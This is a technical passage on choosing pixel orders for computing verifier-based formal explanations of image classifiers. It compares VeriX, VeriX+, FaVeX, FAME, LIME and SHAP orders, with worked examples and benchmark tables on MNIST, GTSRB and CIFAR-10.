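Taking absolute values would order these two pixels correctly, but it doesn't always work. A black pixel can only get brighter. If reversing it raises the score of the predicted class, its sensitivity is negative and the pixel is probably harmless. The signed score correctly puts such a pixel early in the order, while the absolute value would put it late. The sign therefore helps for pixels that are fully black or white, as most MNIST pixels are, but is misleading for pixels in between, which are common in photographs.

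The choice of score can also affect how people interpret an explanation. For "road work" and "no passing" signs, which have dark shapes on white, Wu and colleagues found that the explanation lay in the white area and concluded that this area contains the essential features. Deletion gives dark pixels scores near zero, so the loop tests them before any white pixel whose deletion harms the prediction. Pixels tested late are the most likely to stay fixed. The network may well depend on the white area, but this order would favour that result even if it did not.

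### Interval bounds on the class score

Deletion and reversal also ignore the radius. Reversal can move a pixel from 0 to 1 when the proof allows a change of only 0.05. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, the latest account of VeriX+, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the whole allowed range instead of a single test value. For each pixel, they let it vary by up to $\epsilon$, fix all the others, and compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. A higher bound means the pixel can lower the score less, so the loop tests pixels from the highest bound to the lowest.

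The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation. It passes a lower and an upper limit through the network instead of a single number. In the small network:

1. The pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. Before the ReLU, the first neuron ranges from $4 \times 0.4 - 1 = 0.6$ to $4 \times 0.6 - 1 = 1.4$, and the second from −0.6 to 0.2.
3. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so $h_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2.
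4. The score of "2" is lowest when $h_1$ is as small and $h_2$ as large as possible, which gives $2 + 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 = 2.2$.

The true minimum is 2.6, at $z = 0.4$. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest value of $h_1$, at $z = 0.4$, with the largest value of $h_2$, at $z = 0.6$, and the pixel cannot take both values at once. Interval propagation does not account for the two neurons depending on the same pixel. The CROWN method keeps some of that dependence by bounding the neurons with linear functions of the input, which takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds.

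These bounds deal with the sign problem because the range covers movement in both directions, and with black pixels because VeriX+ cuts the range off at the limits of brightness. The method needs one bound computation per pixel. With intervals, each computation takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, and Wu and colleagues compute the bounds for all pixels in parallel.

### Bounds on the margin

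A drop in the predicted class's score matters only if a rival class's score does not drop as well. De Palma and colleagues object that the VeriX+ score leaves out rival classes. Their system, FaVeX, sorts pixels by a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and its rivals, which the verifier must later show is above zero.

In the earlier example, the network gives the handwritten "2" a score of 9.0 for "2" and 6.5 for "7". Suppose pixel A can lower both scores by the same amount, up to 0.3, and pixel B can raise the score for "7" by up to 0.6 without affecting the score for "2". VeriX+ bounds the score for "2", at 8.7 for A and 9.0 for B, so it tests B first. FaVeX bounds the gap between the scores, at 2.5 for A and 1.9 for B, so it tests A first. Freeing A doesn't change the gap, so FaVeX has the better order here.

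The table shows what each score makes of the pixel in the small network, whose true cost is 0.4.

| Order | Score for each pixel | Tested first | Result for the example pixel | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | predicted loss of margin | lowest | 0 | one backward pass |
| Deletion | drop in class score when the pixel turns black | lowest | 1 | one run per pixel |
| Reversal | drop in class score when brightness $x_i$ becomes $1 - x_i$ | lowest | 0 | one run per pixel |
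| VeriX+ | lower bound on class score | highest | 2.2, down from 3 | one bound per pixel |
| FaVeX | lower bound on margin | highest | 0.6, down from 1 | one bound per pixel |

The FaVeX entry bounds the difference $1 - 2h_2$ directly. Bounding the two classes separately and then subtracting would give $2.2 - 2.4 = -0.2$, which is far too pessimistic.

### Sensitivity orders against random orders

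In the original VeriX experiments of 2023, MNIST explanations averaged 180.6 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294.2 with random orders, a 39% reduction. On GTSRB traffic signs, the averages were 357.0 and 383.5, a reduction of only 7%. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an incomplete verifier, the reduction was again larger for digits (330.8 against 467.4 pixels) than for signs (385.2 against 400.2).

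They also computed 100 explanations for each of the first ten images in the MNIST test set, using 100 random pixel orders. The sensitivity order almost always produced a smaller explanation than the random orders did, and often a much smaller one.

In example two, the feature to keep was the least influential one, and 18 of the 24 orders lead to the one-feature explanation, but the ascending order does not. If the MNIST network behaved like that, random orders would usually have done better than the ascending order. They rarely did, so at least for these ten digits, pixels that have little effect alone mostly have little effect together.

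Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that their order is a reasonable way to approach the smallest explanation. The comparison supports little more than the claim that their order is better than chance. A hundred orders are a tiny fraction of the possible orders of 784 pixels, and if very few orders lead to a much smaller explanation, a random sample would miss them.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* also compares orders on MNIST, where processing the pixels in their stored order again gave larger explanations than ordering them by the VeriX score. The paper describes the VeriX order as descending sensitivity, but VeriX frees the least sensitive pixels first. Anyone who reimplements the order should check its direction, because using the wrong direction in example one freed the most influential feature.

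### Results of the VeriX+ order

For VeriX+, Wu and colleagues computed explanations for the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out images whose class could not change within the radius. The table gives the average number of pixels per explanation with the older sensitivity order and the bound-based one. The radius is 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | Reduction |
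|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% |

The two columns differ only in pixel order. The new order shrinks the explanations from 150.2 to 91.2 pixels on a transformer network that estimates an aircraft's position on the taxiway. It makes hardly any difference on digits.

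A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the older order, based on the VeriX score, helped little on colour images. Wu and colleagues ran one program with a plain sequential order and another group's program with the VeriX score. On the convolutional MNIST network, explanations averaged 158.2 pixels with the sequential order and 85.7 with the VeriX score, a large improvement. But the score did worse than no ranking on the convolutional GTSRB network, where the averages were 464.7 and 479.2, and on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where they were 558.2 and 609.3. The bound-based order averaged 82.4 pixels on MNIST, 275.1 on GTSRB and 488.6 on CIFAR-10.

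The comparison isn't quite fair to the VeriX score, because the sequential order was used with QuickXplain, which splits the untested pixels into two halves. If QuickXplain cannot free the whole first half but can free the whole second half, it frees the second half at once, departing from the given order. On the convolutional GTSRB network, it reduced the VeriX-order explanations from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels, so it could account for the VeriX score's small deficit on that network. It reduced the bound-based explanations only from 355.8 to 355.3 pixels, so it helped much less when the order was better.

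The weaknesses described above would explain the split between digits and colour images. Reversal suits pixels that are nearly black or nearly white, and the sign of the score is usually reliable for them. Photographs contain many intermediate values, for which the sign can mislead. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no experiment in these papers isolates the cause, for instance by running the VeriX order with absolute values.

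### Whether the MNIST explanations were already near the minimum

Wu and colleagues offered a different account in the 2024 version of the VeriX+ paper. They guessed that the older order already produced nearly the smallest possible explanations on MNIST, which left little room for improvement. The 2026 version omits this guess.

The small gain is weak evidence that the explanations are close to the minimum size. Both orders rank pixels by what each can do alone, so both would make the same mistakes where pixels interact, and they could agree closely while both are far from the minimum. Confirming the guess would require a lower limit on the size of the minimum explanation. One way to get this limit is to find counterexamples that change separate groups of pixels. Every explanation must contain a pixel from each group, so ten groups would mean at least ten pixels. The removal loop's counterexamples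 do not provide this limit by themselves, because they tend to share the pixels the loop has already freed.

Evidence against the guess is easier to find, because any smaller explanation of the same image shows that the larger one was not the minimum. On another MNIST network at a radius of 10%, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 91.26 pixels with the VeriX order and 70.90 with one of their own. The explanations from the VeriX order were therefore, on average, at least 28.7% larger than the minimum. On the networks that the guess was about, the new order removed only 4% or 5% of the pixels, and it is not known how many more could be removed.

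### Class score against margin

De Palma and colleagues compared four orders using the same program and verifier. They computed the margin bound in two ways, with intervals and with α-CROWN, which refines CROWN by adjusting its linear functions to tighten the final bound. FC-10x2 and FC-50x2 are small networks with two layers of 10 or 50 neurons, and CNN-3 and CNN-7 are convolutional networks with three and seven layers. The table gives the average explanation size.

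| Dataset, network and radius | VeriX | VeriX+ | FaVeX, intervals | FaVeX, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC-10x2, 10% | 91.26 | 72.08 | 70.90 | 79.85 |
| MNIST, FC-50x2, 20% | 94.02 | 77.46 | 82.74 | 102.35 |
| MNIST, CNN-3, 25% | 282.80 | 247.40 | 254.70 | 289.90 |
| MNIST, CNN-7, 25% | 547.00 | 429.33 | 456.67 | 552.33 |
| GTSRB, FC-10x2, 5% | 737.02 | 357.26 | 355.52 | 352.26 |
| GTSRB, FC-50x2, 10% | 851.64 | 289.56 | 287.25 | 287.02 |
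| CIFAR-10, FC-50x2, 2/255 | 310.56 | 222.66 | 220.96 | 204.23 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-3, 8/255 | 765.50 | 468.90 | 466.40 | 462.10 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7, 16/255 | 945.00 | 735.67 | 729.33 | 733.33 |

The averages cover 100 images for the FC networks, ten for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7. The verifier often ran out of time on the convolutional networks, and the sizes there include the pixels it could not decide about.

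The results on colour images support the argument for the margin, but the gain is small. Both FaVeX orders outperform VeriX+ in all five rows, usually by about 1% and at most by 9%. On MNIST, the older VeriX+ order performs best on three of the four networks, although it does not account for the rival classes. Its lead over the interval version of FaVeX there is 3% to 6%.

On three of the four MNIST networks, ordering pixels by α-CROWN bounds gives larger explanations than even the original VeriX order. This is harder to explain, because α-CROWN bounds are tighter than interval bounds and should therefore estimate the network's sensitivity to each pixel more accurately. De Palma and colleagues note that α-CROWN does worse on digits but don't say why.

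The small network suggests one possible reason. The interval bound of 2.2 assumed that $h_1$ was at its lowest and $h_2$ at its highest, which a single pixel cannot bring about but several pixels varying together may. A loose bound therefore gives a higher sensitivity score to pixels whose effects cancel out when they vary alone, and these pixels can have a large effect when others vary too. A tight bound measures the effect of the pixel alone more exactly, which is the wrong quantity when pixels interact. If this is right, loose bounds should help more on networks with strong interaction, but nobody has tested that yet.

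### Freeing pixels in batches without a preset order

Boumazouza and colleagues argue that a program can do without a fixed order. Their system, FAME, looks for a whole batch of pixels that it can free together. They use CROWN to compute, for every rival class $i$, a linear upper bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class $c$. If only the pixels in a set $A$ are free, the bound has the form

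$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}$$

Here $b_i$ is the value of the bound on the unaltered picture, and $c_{ij}$ is the most that pixel $j$ can add to it. Rival $i$ cannot overtake the predicted class as long as the right-hand side is at most zero. FAME therefore looks for the largest set of pixels whose $c_{ij}$ sum to at most $-b_i$ for every rival $i$. Because the bound is linear, the pixels' contributions to it add up even though their true effects don't, so the problem becomes a pessimistic version of example one.

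With one rival, picking pixels in order of how much of the budget they use, smallest first, solves this problem exactly. With several, it is a knapsack problem (choosing items under several weight limits at once), which is NP-hard. As a shortcut, FAME computes the largest share of any one budget that each pixel would use and picks the pixel with the smallest such share. In the earlier example with features $p$, $q$ and $r$ and the rivals "7" and "3", this rule starts with $p$, which uses half of both budgets, and so misses the one-feature explanation, as MaxMin did.

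Bounds that hold when all 784 pixels vary are usually too loose to free any pixels. FAME therefore computes bounds assuming that at most $m$ pixels vary, accepts at most $m$ pixels into the batch, and tries different values of $m$. It keeps the largest batch, computes new bounds with those pixels free and $m$ others allowed to vary, and repeats this until it finds no more pixels to free. It then tests the remaining pixels individually with CROWN. An optional last step runs VeriX+ with a complete verifier, which makes the result minimal.

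FAME does rank pixels, but it doesn't need a single order fixed in advance. It sorts the pixels within each batch by cost and updates the costs after every round. The optional last step uses a VeriX+ order.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the full procedure with VeriX+ alone, at the same radii as in the VeriX+ experiments:

| Dataset and network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
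| MNIST, fully connected | 280.16 | 224.41 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.78 | 113.53 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.42 | 332.66 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.28 | 322.42 |

They describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but the third row contradicts this. That row also warrants some caution, because for the same network they report explanations averaging 243.18 pixels after one round of batch freeing and 332.74 after repeated rounds. Additional rounds can only free more pixels, so the averages may not cover the same images. The two MNIST rows show reductions of 20% and 29%, which is further evidence that a bound-based order can leave explanations of digits well above the minimum size. These results use the 5% radius from the original experiments, but apparently different networks, since VeriX+ alone averages far more pixels here than in its own paper.

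Solving the knapsack problem exactly helped little. It produced explanations 6 to 9 pixels smaller than the shortcut's in a single round, but after repeated rounds the shortcut's explanations were slightly smaller on both MNIST networks. The size of the explanations depends more on the bounds than on how pixels are chosen within them.

### Which order to try first

The VeriX+ order with interval bounds is a sensible default. It needs no tuning, and in the comparison by De Palma and colleagues, its explanations were never more than about 9% larger than those from the best of the four orders. For colour images, the margin bound with α-CROWN is also worth trying. A plain gradient order would take less computation than either, but neither De Palma and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured one. Every order leads to a valid explanation, so someone with time to spare can run several and keep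 the smallest.

One way to test a sensitivity order is to run the loop on a few images with that order, a sequential order and a handful of random orders, keeping the network, radius and verifier the same. If the sensitivity order isn't clearly better than the others, its scores carry little information about this network. A large reduction by QuickXplain can also be a sign of a poor order. On the convolutional GTSRB network, QuickXplain removed 11% of the pixels from the explanations with the VeriX order and almost none with the VeriX+ order.

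The record of a single run can also be used to check the ordering. In a linear classifier with one rival class, the ascending order frees every pixel until the first failure and none after it. Real networks come fairly close to this, since De Palma and colleagues found that long runs of removable pixels become much rarer once a single pixel has failed its test. If the loop keeps freeing many pixels late in the run, the scores have placed pixels the network is less sensitive to after ones it is more sensitive to.

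A tidy record does not prove that the order is good, though. The ascending order in example two also leaves a tidy record, but it gives the worst possible result. Comparing it with a few random orders would reveal the mistake.

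## Ordering pixels by LIME, SHAP and other attribution scores

A single-pixel score cannot detect features that matter only in combination, which is why ascending order failed in example two. LIME and SHAP change many features at once, so they can detect such combinations. Both are also widely used, so someone who wants a formal explanation may already have a LIME map to use as a feature order. However, two published tests had discouraging results, possibly because of how LIME alters images.

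### How LIME scores an image

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure:

1. Cut the picture into $d$ superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both position and colour.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, toss a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays or gets painted over, by default with its own mean colour.
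3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. Its coefficients are the scores, and users usually look at the superpixels with the five largest.

If a share $t$ of the superpixels is painted over, the copy's weight is

$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

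where $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. The original has a weight of 1, a copy with half its superpixels missing has 0.50, and a copy with three quarters missing has 0.14.

LIME is less local than these weights make it appear. With 60 superpixels, the coin tosses nearly always remove between 20 and 40 of them, and fewer than one copy in a billion keeps 54 or more. LIME therefore mostly measures what a superpixel contributes when about half of the picture is missing.

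The scores also depend on the superpixel boundaries. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) takes its superpixels from a large pretrained segmentation model, on the grounds that their quality affects the quality of the explanation.

### How SHAP scores an image

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start with a picture in which every feature has its replacement value, and restore the features one at a time in random order. A feature's score is the average change in the output at the moment of its return, over all possible orders:

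$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the coalition $S$ have their original values. The scores add up to the output for the original picture minus the output for the picture with every feature replaced. With 60 features there are about $10^{18}$ coalitions, so programs estimate the average from a sample.

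### A case with four superpixels

Suppose a picture of a "2" has four superpixels: the upper curve A, a small stroke B that makes the digit look more like a "7", the base C, and the black background D. We paint each subset of the superpixels black and record the margin. Painting D black changes nothing, so there are only eight different pictures.

| A | B | C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 2.5 |
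| present | present | black | 0.5 |
| present | black | present | 3.5 |
| present | black | black | 1.5 |
| black | present | present | −0.5 |
| black | present | black | −0.5 |
| black | black | present | 0.5 |
| black | black | black | 0.5 |

If all copies have equal weight, a superpixel's coefficient is the average margin with it minus the average margin without it. For A this is 2.0 − 0 = 2. The coefficients of B, C and D are −1, 1 and 0. C's coefficient is 1 because the base C adds 2 points when the curve A is present and nothing when A is missing, and LIME averages the two cases.

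The default closeness weights change the coefficients to 2.38 for A, −0.98 for B, 1.38 for C and 0.02 for D, but not their order. SHAP gives 2, −1, 1 and 0 because it splits the joint contribution of A and C equally. Sorting either set of scores from lowest to highest gives B, D, C, A.

Example two shows why these methods are worth considering. Changing $u$ lowered the margin by one point, but only if another feature changed too. If LIME switches each feature between its original value and its most harmful allowed value, and weights all samples equally, $u$ lowers the margin by 0.875 on average and each of the others by 0.225. The loop then tests the other three first, frees them all and returns {$u$}, the minimum explanation. SHAP gives $u$ a score of 0.75 and each of the others about 0.18, which leads to the same result.

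### From superpixel scores to a pixel order

Several choices matter more when a LIME map is used to order features than when it is only viewed. One is which output to record. The margin is better than the class probability, which hardly changes while the classifier is very confident.

Another choice is whether to sort by signed or absolute coefficients. A negative coefficient, like B's, means that painting over the superpixel raises the margin. The sign is useful if the freed pixels can only move towards the replacement colour, as white pixels do when the replacement is black. With mean-colour replacement, painting makes some pixels in the superpixel brighter and others darker, while the verifier lets most of them move either way. The sign is then a poor predictor of the verifier's result, so absolute values are safer.

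The replacement colour can also hide a superpixel's influence. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important superpixel can get a coefficient near zero if the replacement resembles the original. A superpixel of uniform colour always gets zero under mean-colour replacement, apart from sampling noise and small side effects of the fit. On MNIST, both mean colour and black leave the black background unchanged, so the loop tests the background first. This in effect removes the dark parts of the image before the light ones, which Ignatiev and colleagues suggested as one option. Medium grey would avoid the problem on digits because it brightens black pixels and darkens white ones, the only directions in which they can change.

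LIME gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so the user needs another rule to order the pixels within each superpixel. Reading order would tend to keep the lower part of each superpixel, the same bias that Ignatiev and colleagues found for whole digits. Sorting by the interval bounds of VeriX+ would be better, but those bounds could be used to order the whole image without LIME. Making every pixel its own superpixel removes the ties, but then LIME has to fit 784 coefficients and a constant from 1,000 perturbed copies of an MNIST digit.

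There is little theory to say how many copies make the order stable. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle on a fixed limit as the number of copies $n$ grows. If the output never exceeds $M$ in size, the coefficients are within a distance $\tau$ of the limit with probability at least $1-\eta$ once $n$ reaches the order of

$$\max(M, M^2)\,\tau^{-2}\,d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

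At the default $\nu$, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. This many copies is enough, but far fewer may also be enough, so the theorem does not show whether 1,000 is too few. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or $\nu$ is small.

With equal weights, a LIME coefficient's standard error is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of the linear model on a single copy and $n$ is the number of copies. If $\sigma$ is 1 point of margin, 1,000 copies give a standard error of 0.06, so two superpixels whose coefficients differ by 0.05 can easily swap places in the ranking. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. One can run LIME with several random seeds and compare the sizes of the resulting formal explanations. Comparing the rankings would be too strict, because swaps among superpixels that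 the loop frees anyway do little harm.

### LIME's limit and gradient orders

The limit has a simple form when the classifier's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$. If $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$ and $r_u$ is the replacement value, then

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

The result doesn't depend on $\nu$. The integrated gradients method also multiplies $x_u - r_u$ by a rate of change for each pixel, namely the average gradient along a straight path from the original picture to the replaced one. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so LIME's limit for each superpixel is exactly the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

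For other classifiers, the resemblance has been observed in experiments but not proved. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the superpixels that the two methods ranked highest on 1,000 images per dataset. The overlap below is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists of five would have an overlap of about 0.05 on the photographs.

| Images and network | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
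|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 layers | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Photographs, MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Photographs, DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Photographs, InceptionV3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five superpixels, which is well above chance. But the lists cover only the largest positive scores, and the removal loop starts from the bottom of the ranking, where the experiment did not measure agreement.

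Even for a linear classifier, LIME can give a worse order than the plain gradient, because it multiplies each weight by the distance from the replacement colour. For example, suppose a black pixel has weight −2, a white pixel has weight 0.5, and each is its own superpixel. At a radius of 5%, brightening the black pixel can lower the margin by up to 0.1, and darkening the white one by up to 0.025. The gradient order correctly tests the white pixel first. With black as the replacement, LIME scores the black pixel 0 and the white pixel 0.5, so the loop tests the black one first. With medium grey, the scores are 1 and 0.25, so the loop correctly tests the white one first.

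Summing over a superpixel can cause another error. If one pixel contributes 3 and its neighbour −3, the superpixel's score is zero, although freeing either pixel may change the network's output substantially. Integrated gradients avoid this if the user takes the absolute value of each pixel's score before summing. They also give every pixel its own score and take less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 gradient computations per image for integrated gradients, compared with 1,000 runs of the network for LIME.

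Averaging gradients along the path is meant to help when a network is very confident, because the gradient at the original picture can then be close to zero and give almost no information about which parts matter. But most of the path lies far outside a radius of 5%. If the margin is flat within the radius and drops only much further away, freeing the pixel on its own is harmless, and the plain gradient gives the better score. If the margin starts to fall just inside the edge of the radius, as in the small network with two hidden neurons, the plain gradient doesn't reflect the drop, but an average over the path may.

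### Whole superpixels against small changes

LIME masks entire superpixels, while the verifier lets the value of each freed pixel change slightly, independently of its neighbours. They therefore test the network's response to different changes, and their results can differ greatly.

Suppose each of the four superpixels in the picture of the "2" has 196 pixels. At a radius of 5%, freeing one pixel reduces the margin by 0.004 in A, 0.003 in B, 0.002 in C and 0.011 in D, and the total reduction is the sum over all freed pixels. The reduction is largest in D because brightening the background can create strokes of another digit. LIME never brightened the background, so its data don't reflect this effect. The table shows how many pixels the loop frees before it uses up the margin of 2.5.

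| Order | A | B | C | D | Size of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, signed: B, D, C, A | 0 | 196 | 4 | 173 | 411 |
| LIME, absolute: D, B, C, A | 0 | 114 | 0 | 196 | 474 |
| True cost: C, B, A, D | 196 | 196 | 196 | 66 | 130 |

A random order would leave about 280 pixels, so LIME is worse than chance in this made-up case. The order also changes what the explanation seems to show. Both LIME orders keep all of the upper curve, which looks convincing, while the order by true cost keeps only background pixels.

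One remedy is for LIME to move each pixel in a superpixel to whichever end of its allowed range the gradient indicates is more harmful, instead of painting over the superpixel. The scores would then describe changes that the verifier also permits, and they could still capture interactions, as in example two. This variant would need its own test, because the gradient can indicate the wrong end.

### Measured sizes

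*Explaining, Fast and Slow* compares a pixel order based on Shapley values with two other orders on MNIST. The network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the radius is 1%. The values after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Feature order | Pixels in the explanation | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX sensitivity | 153.24 ± 135.73 | 90.26 ± 44.54 |
| Shapley values | 175.70 ± 150.09 | 93.10 ± 45.39 |
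| Reading order | 231.46 ± 160.73 | 98.10 ± 46.42 |

Explanations are 24% smaller with the Shapley order than with reading order, and 34% smaller with the sensitivity order. The times differ much less between the orders.

Explanation sizes vary a lot from one digit to the next. If the averages cover 100 images, as in the paper's comparison with heuristic methods, each has a standard error of 14 to 16 pixels. The 22-pixel gap between the sensitivity and Shapley orders could then be due to chance, although an image-by-image comparison might show a more consistent difference. The 78-pixel gap between the sensitivity order and reading order is much harder to attribute to chance.

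So Shapley values give the loop useful information, but on this network they have no visible advantage over a simpler score. Their ability to detect interactions either matters little here or does not make up for the method's other weaknesses. The result covers only one network at one small radius and is not direct evidence about LIME.

In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) tried LIME as the feature order for a related problem, finding contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they were allowed to vary while the others stayed fixed, rather than a set that guarantees the decision. They tested their search on images of digits and traffic signs, and say that LIME "performs poorly" compared with pixel sensitivity. Many features that LIME ranked highly were not in the explanation,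 and some that it ranked low were relevant to it. They give no explanation sizes for the LIME order.

We would expect this pattern if LIME measures the wrong range of changes, but coarse superpixels, a poor choice of replacement colour or too few copies could also produce it. The pattern alone doesn't show that LIME's map describes the network incorrectly, since a decision can have many explanations and a feature missing from one may appear in another.

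A test that separates these causes would use one network, one complete verifier and about 100 images. For each image, it would compute formal explanations with the following orders:

- LIME with black, mean-colour and grey replacement, each with several random seeds
- LIME's superpixels in random order, with the same rule for the pixels inside them
- integrated gradients, both for single pixels and summed over the superpixels
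- the plain gradient, the VeriX score and the VeriX+ bounds

If LIME's explanations are no smaller than those from the shuffled superpixels, its coefficients don't help the loop. If integrated gradients do much better for single pixels than for superpixels, the superpixels are too coarse. Repeating the test at larger radii would check whether LIME is held back by making larger changes to the image than the verifier allows. LIME should do about as well as the other orders once the allowed changes are close in size to its own.

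## Running time, verifier limits and their effect on size

The loop makes 784 verifier calls for an MNIST digit, whatever order it follows. In the VeriX+ experiments, Wu and colleagues needed 439.2 seconds per explanation on the convolutional MNIST network, or about half a second per pixel. De Palma and colleagues needed 14,318 seconds on CNN-7, a much larger network, or about 18 seconds per pixel, even with a faster program. A program can save time by making fewer calls or by making each call easier, but if it still runs out of time, the explanation gets larger.

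### Why a single call can take so long

A verifier may have to split the problem at every ReLU neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. The small network used earlier to compare sensitivity scores has a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(4z - 2.2)$ from a pixel of brightness $z = 0.5$. At a radius of 0.05, the neuron's input lies between −0.4 and 0, so its output is always zero and the verifier does not need to split. At a radius of 0.1, the input lies between −0.6 and 0.2, and the verifier may have to treat the two signs as separate cases.

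Twenty such neurons can produce $2^{20}$ cases, about a million, and a hundred can produce about $10^{30}$. CNN-7 has about 230,000 ReLU neurons. Most calls never come near the worst case, because an early proof or counterexample makes further splits unnecessary. The hardest calls tend to be those where the class cannot change but comes close to changing, because no counterexample exists and the bounds must be very tight to prove that the class stays the same.

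The calls also tend to get harder as the loop proceeds. Each freed pixel widens the range of inputs to the neurons, so more neurons can have either sign. In VeriX, Wu and colleagues limited each call to 300 seconds. If all 784 calls for a digit reached that limit, one explanation would take 65 hours.

### Testing several features in one call

If the verifier can prove in one call that ten features are safe to free together, it doesn't need a separate call for each. VeriX+ finds such batches with either binary search or QuickXplain, both of which start by testing half of the features.

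This example has eight features whose effects on the margin add up, as in example one. The margin starts at 9.5. Freeing each of features 1 to 6 reduces it by 1, feature 7 by 3 and feature 8 by 6. A set is safe to free if the total reduction is below 9.5.

In the order 1 to 8, binary search proceeds as follows:

1. It tests features 1 to 4. The total is 4, so it frees them.
2. It tests features 5 to 8 as well. The total is 15, so it has to split this half.
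3. It tests 5 and 6. The total is 6, so it frees them.
4. It tests 7 and 8. The total is 15, so it splits them.
5. It tests 7. The total is 9, so it frees it.
6. It tests 8. The total is 15, so 8 stays fixed.

The explanation is {8}, found in six calls instead of eight. QuickXplain needs four calls because it splits what remains immediately after freeing a batch. It tests 1 to 4, then 5 and 6, then 7, then 8.

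The reverse order, 8 to 1, is the worst for these features. The one-at-a-time loop frees features 8 and 7, cannot free any more, and returns the remaining six. The table shows both procedures with this order. Each number is the total cost of all features free in that test, including those freed earlier.

| Call | Binary search tests | Result | QuickXplain tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 11, split | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 11, not freed |
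| 2 | 8, 7 | 9, freed | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, freed |
| 3 | 6, 5 | 11, split | 8, 7 | 13, not freed |
| 4 | 6 | 10, fixed | 6, 5 | 6, freed |
| 5 | 5 | 10, fixed | 8 | 12, not freed |
| 6 | 4, 3 | 11, split | 7 | 9, freed |
| 7 | 4 | 10, fixed | 8 | 15, fixed |
| 8 | 3 | 10, fixed | | |
| 9 | 2 | 10, fixed | | |
| 10 | 1 | 10, fixed | | |

Binary search returns the same six features as the loop, and takes two calls more. QuickXplain returns {8}, the minimum explanation, in seven calls. (Its last call is redundant, since feature 8 had already failed in call 5 with fewer features free.)

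With a complete verifier, binary search returns the same explanation as the loop. If a batch is safe to free, the loop would also free its features, one at a time, because every subset of a safe set is safe. If the batch is not safe, binary search splits it and works through the parts in the original order, so it frees or fixes every earlier feature before it fixes a later one.

QuickXplain can depart from the order by freeing the second half of the features before deciding which of the first half to fix. This compensated for a bad order in the table, but it can also make the explanation larger. Suppose the margin is again 9.5, freeing the first four features uses 1, 1, 1 and 9 of it, and freeing each of the next four uses 2.3. The loop frees the first three features and two of the last four, which leaves a minimal explanation of three fixed features. QuickXplain frees the entire second half,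 which uses 9.2, and then has to fix all four features of the first half, which also form a minimal explanation.

Neither procedure saves calls when most features have to stay fixed. If all eight features are needed, binary search takes 11 calls and QuickXplain takes 14. For 784 pixels, binary search takes 1,295 calls in the worst case and QuickXplain takes 1,566. If every pixel can be freed, binary search takes two calls and QuickXplain takes ten.

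### Savings on real networks

VeriX+ also changes the order in which the verifier checks the rival classes within a call. It starts with the rival that has the highest score on the original picture, a method Wu and colleagues call confidence ranking. If freeing a pixel can change the class, the new class is most likely to be this rival, so the first check is often enough to end the call. Confidence ranking can't shorten a successful proof, which has to rule out all nine rivals.

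The table gives the average seconds per explanation. The first four time columns use the older VeriX order, and the last uses VeriX+'s bound-based order.

| Dataset and network | One by one | With ranking | Ranking, binary search | Ranking, QuickXplain | Ranking, binary search, VeriX+ order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 92.3 | 81.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 28.4 |
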